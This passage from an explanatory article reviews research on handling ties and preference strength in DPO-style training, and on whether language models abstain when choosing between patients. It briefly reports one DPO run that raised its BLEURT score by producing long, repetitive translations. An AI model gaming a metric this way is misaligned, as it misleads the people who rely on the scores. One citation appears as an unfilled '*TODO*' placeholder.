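| Rao-Kupper (λ = 1.10) | 0.75 / 0.29 / 0.05 | 0 / −0.67 / −0.94 |
| Davidson (ν = 2) | 0.50 / 0.27 / 0.12 | 0 / −0.23 / −0.38 |

For a clear pair, the Rao-Kupper loss is the DPO loss with an offset of λ. When the gap equals the offset, here 1.10, the loss still pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.50, as DPO does at a gap of zero, and the push weakens beyond that but never stops. A tied pair pulls the gap towards zero, more strongly the further the gap is from zero. If one rater names a winner and another declares a tie on the same pair, the two forces balance at a gap of 1.27 in the Rao-Kupper model and 2.20 in the Davidson model.

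If a developer arbitrarily picks a winner for a tied pair, plain DPO pushes the two responses apart as it would for any other pair.

Ties also keep the language model close to the reference copy. If raters prefer w to l with probability p, the ideal DPO model satisfies

π(w)/π(l) = π₀(w)/π₀(l) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.9 and β = 0.5, training multiplies the ratio by 81. With β = 0.1, it multiplies it by about 3.5 billion. For a tie, p is one half and training leaves the ratio unchanged, so the model can still produce one response more often than the other if it did so before.

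The loss depends only on this ratio, so a tied pair gives no information about whether the responses are good. If a voter clicks "both are bad" and the developer records a tie, training does not make either response less likely.

### Translations and summaries

Chen and colleagues tested these losses on translation and summarization. For Chinese–English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter language model and scored each one with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. For each sentence, they used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties.

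The table shows the best BLEURT score for each method and the lowest KL divergence at which it reached that score. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its reference copy. The table leaves out one plain DPO run that scored 67.7 by producing long, repetitive translations.

| Training | BLEURT | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
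| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 |

Giving the tied pairs a winner in plain DPO made the translations slightly worse. Models trained using the losses with ties avoided this and stayed closer to the reference model. However, plain DPO on clear pairs still scored best at the lowest KL divergence that Chen and colleagues report for it, so a larger β might have brought it closer to the reference model without lowering the score.

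On French–English translation, the results depend on the metric. At a KL divergence of about 11, plain DPO on clear pairs and the Rao-Kupper loss both scored 76.5 on BLEURT. But on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, plain DPO scored 38.9 and the Rao-Kupper loss only 31.3. The Rao-Kupper model's translations were also 20% longer than the human ones. BLEURT was the metric least likely to reveal such a problem, because it was used to label the training pairs. The Davidson loss scored higher than the Rao-Kupper loss on BLEU, at 37.8 for a similar KL divergence, possibly because the Rao-Kupper loss pushes clear pairs apart harder when their gap is small.

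For summarization, Chen and colleagues used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a dataset of human comparisons that didn't mark ties. They trained a DPO model on all the comparisons, then for each post treated the pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the data, into ties.

They then swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained plain DPO again. The resulting model beat human-written summaries 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% before the swap, so the original order of these pairs seems to have contained little useful information.

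With the same β, models trained with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses won 68.0% and 68.8% of the time, while plain DPO without the tied pairs won 63.7%. Plain DPO reached 71.5% with a smaller β, but with a much larger KL divergence. These rates come from 256 summaries judged by a reward model, so each has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gain over plain DPO at the same β could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed.

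The clearest benefit appeared in the reward gaps on new Chinese–English pairs. With β = 0.1, plain DPO trained on clear pairs gave tied translations an average gap of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 13 corresponds to odds of more than 400,000 to 1, so the model had extreme preferences between translations of almost equal quality. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3.

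Chen and colleagues also used the gaps to classify 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 ties. With the Rao-Kupper rule, the model trained with plain DPO on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The model trained with ties correctly classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

These results show that a language model can learn which pairs a metric scores as close. BLEURT gives every translation a single score, so the ties in the translation data came only from close scores, while human raters may abstain for other reasons. A developer who treated human abstentions as ties could therefore train a model to treat responses as similar when their quality differs a lot.

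### Correcting for missing ties

Liu and colleagues first tried to improve training on data without ties. They applied their bias correction to DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses released by Anthropic. They trained a model with 160 million parameters and measured how often it gave the higher reward to the preferred response in a test pair. Accuracy was 53.3% without the correction, and 55.8%, 60.4% and 59.6% with θ set to 2, 5 and 10, respectively.

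All four figures are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test of about 240 pairs. In that case, the best model got 145 right instead of 128, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Liu and colleagues also chose θ = 5 because it did best on this test, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and had two larger language models compare its responses with those of a model trained with plain DPO. Excluding ties and cases that the judges refused to evaluate, the corrected model won 55.8% of comparisons according to Llama 3 70B and 53.7% according to Qwen2 72B. Liu and colleagues do not report how many comparisons remained, so it is unclear how much of the advantage could be due to chance.

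The correction assumes that raters without a tie option choose at random, and its steps as printed would increase the bias. The better accuracy could instead come from a small model learning faster in a single pass through the data. With θ = 5, the printed steps multiply small gaps inside the loss by 1.8, which for those gaps has much the same effect as a larger β.

### Ties labelled by language models

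In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the same two large models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties, about 0.5% of the dataset, and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, about 2%. Human voters on Chatbot Arena and its offshoots declared draws in 30–40% of comparisons. The responses and instructions differed, so these rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that language models may be poor substitutes for undecided raters.

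Ties this rare would hardly affect training on the full dataset, so Liu and colleagues built smaller training sets with different shares of ties and compared plain DPO with the Rao-Kupper loss. The Rao-Kupper model's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was tied. The model did better with Llama's labels than with Qwen's, perhaps because Qwen labeled too many pairs as ties.

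The result with only tied pairs doesn't show that keeping them helps. DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every gap is zero. A tied pair has no effect on training at a gap of zero, so the Rao-Kupper model would have stayed as it began. Plain DPO learned from human choices between responses that another model had called equal, and the comparison suggests that this was worse than not training at all. A developer could avoid that harm by deleting the tied pairs.

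*TODO* (2024) also extends DPO to three outcomes and reports better results than plain DPO on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. A fairer test of the value of ties would compare a three-outcome loss on all the data with plain DPO on only the clear pairs, as Chen and colleagues did.

### A theoretical argument for half-votes

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives a different reason to keep ties. It lets a label take any value between 0 and 1, such as ½ for a tie or a higher value for "slightly better", and assumes that the average label for a pair equals the Bradley-Terry probability σ(d). Because the loss is linear in the label, the average loss is then lowest at the true gap, as it is with ordinary votes.

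Allowing ties makes the labels less noisy. Suppose two responses are equally good and half of the raters see no difference. If every rater has to pick one, the labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and their variance is 0.25. If the undecided raters can answer ½, the variance falls to 0.125.

The paper proves that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Models that can fit random labels well may do much worse on new data than on their training data, and a lower complexity gives a tighter limit on that difference. The paper also reports that including some tied pairs improved reward models in its experiments.

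The argument depends on the assumption about the average label, which fails in the margin model. There, half-votes would reduce the noise but leave the estimated gap too small. A tie loss such as Rao-Kupper's avoids this bias if its margin is right. Half-votes are easier to use because the developer doesn't have to choose a margin.

### Offsets for strong and weak preferences

When raters clearly prefer one response, an offset changes how strongly training widens the gap between the two responses. At a gap of 2, the push is 0.12 without an offset, 0.27 with an offset of 1 and 0.73 with an offset of 3. The push is positive in every case, so the gap keeps growing even without an offset. Offsets can therefore encode which preferences are strong, but they can't replace ties, which narrow the gap.

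People find it hard to give consistent numerical ratings of strength, so Chittepu and colleagues ask them which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the gap between A and B should be larger than the gap between C and D. Their loss uses the current gap between C and D as the offset for A and B. It holds this offset fixed during the update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference between C and D.

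They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. They paired preferences in two ways. The first made every preference appear equally often as the stronger of a pair. The second paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two.

| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
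|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Offsets from the dataset's scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Comparisons spread equally | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Comparisons chosen at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The most accurate model did not write the best responses. Spreading the comparisons equally helped it classify weak preferences but made it worse on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy, weak comparisons. If so, developers should be careful with nearly tied pairs, because learning their exact order may improve a test score without improving the responses.

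The result also makes accuracy on test pairs a doubtful measure of whether ties help, including in the smallest experiment by Liu and colleagues. But the win rates are also weak evidence, because they come from a reward model that was itself trained on UltraFeedback. That reward model agreed with GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, on only 69% of a sample of 512 prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini compare the strength of preferences in a set of 5,000. The randomly chosen comparisons gave a win rate of 62.2%, while offsets from the dataset's scores gave 56.9%. The researchers discarded the answer whenever GPT-4.1-mini rated two preferences equally strong.

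Khorasani and colleagues allow for the fact that some prompts lead to less reliable answers than others. They use the strength k that raters reported for each preference and estimate a noise scale q for each prompt. Their main loss replaces the gap d with

(d − τk) / q

where τ is a constant. A noisy prompt has a large q, which makes the loss less sensitive to how far the gap is from its offset. An alternative version, d/q − τk, instead requires a larger gap on noisy prompts.

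Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, which is not enough to distinguish a large gap from low noise, so they train a network to predict q from features of the prompt. The prediction may also reflect other errors, so q does not directly measure how uncertain raters were.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, Khorasani and colleagues' best method beat DPO 68.0% of the time on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800. A reward model judged the responses, and ties between the models counted as half-wins. The method also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length, so the gain does not come from the offsets and noise scales alone. Khorasani and colleagues point out that an exact model of the ratings would also need boundaries between the strength categories and a rule for ties.

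### Guessing which pairs are tied

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to find ties in data where every pair has a labelled winner. They assume each label may be correct, reversed or hiding a tie, and use the model's own reward gap to decide which. After some ordinary DPO training, each pair gets a weight for each of the three possibilities. A high gap increases the weight on "correct", and a low gap increases the weight on "reversed". Training then mixes three losses, which widen the gap in the labelled direction, widen it in the opposite direction, or pull it towards zero.

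The method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, while the next-best method for noisy labels won 55.5%. The results varied a lot. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method won 58.8% on UltraFeedback prompts, almost the same as a competing method's 58.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it won only 42.5% against DPO on one benchmark.

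These win rates don't show whether the method finds real ties. The method subtracts the average reward gap from each pair's gap and divides by the standard deviation. It gives "tied" the most weight when the result is near zero, which happens when the pair's gap is close to average. If the average and standard deviation are both 2, a pair with equal rewards gets a value of −1, which counts as evidence that its label is reversed. "Tied" here means that the reward gap gives no clear evidence for trusting or reversing the label, which is different from a rater finding two responses equal.

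### Do language models express indecision?

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, so it matters whether these models abstain when people would. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2026) repeated parts of McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study with language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They presented each model with 14 of the original choices between two patients, 60 times each.

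When the models had to choose a patient, they nearly always gave the same answer to the same question. Between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against the usual choice, compared with 17.3% of human answers. Depending on how one reads the measure, the usual choice for a model is either the human majority's or the model's own.

 A single model asked 60 times is more like one person than like 60 people, so some of this consistency is unsurprising.

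Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin. The models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, used it most, but still much less often than people did. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare with every wording. Newer models may behave differently.

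Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on 30 answers from each of 132 participants and tested them on 10 further answers from each. None of the models flipped a coin before training, but they often did afterwards. The best, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 65.8% of the human answers correctly, up from 45.2% before training. A small neural network trained only on these data reached 66.6%.

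More than 60% of the models' coin flips were still in cases where the participant had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the participant had flipped a coin. In the first study by McElfresh and colleagues, people flipped a coin in about 30% of their answers. If the rate was similar here, about 30% of randomly placed coin flips would have matched a participant's, so the models may have done only slightly better than chance.

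However, a model might fail this test even if it had learned which choices people find difficult. The prompts described the two patients but not the participant, and participants differed greatly in how often they chose to flip a coin. Even a model that predicted exactly what share of people would flip a coin on each question could not predict which people would. A fairer test would compare the model's coin-flip rate on each question with the rate among many people, but that would require many answers to the same question, and each participant in this dataset judged a different set of pairs.
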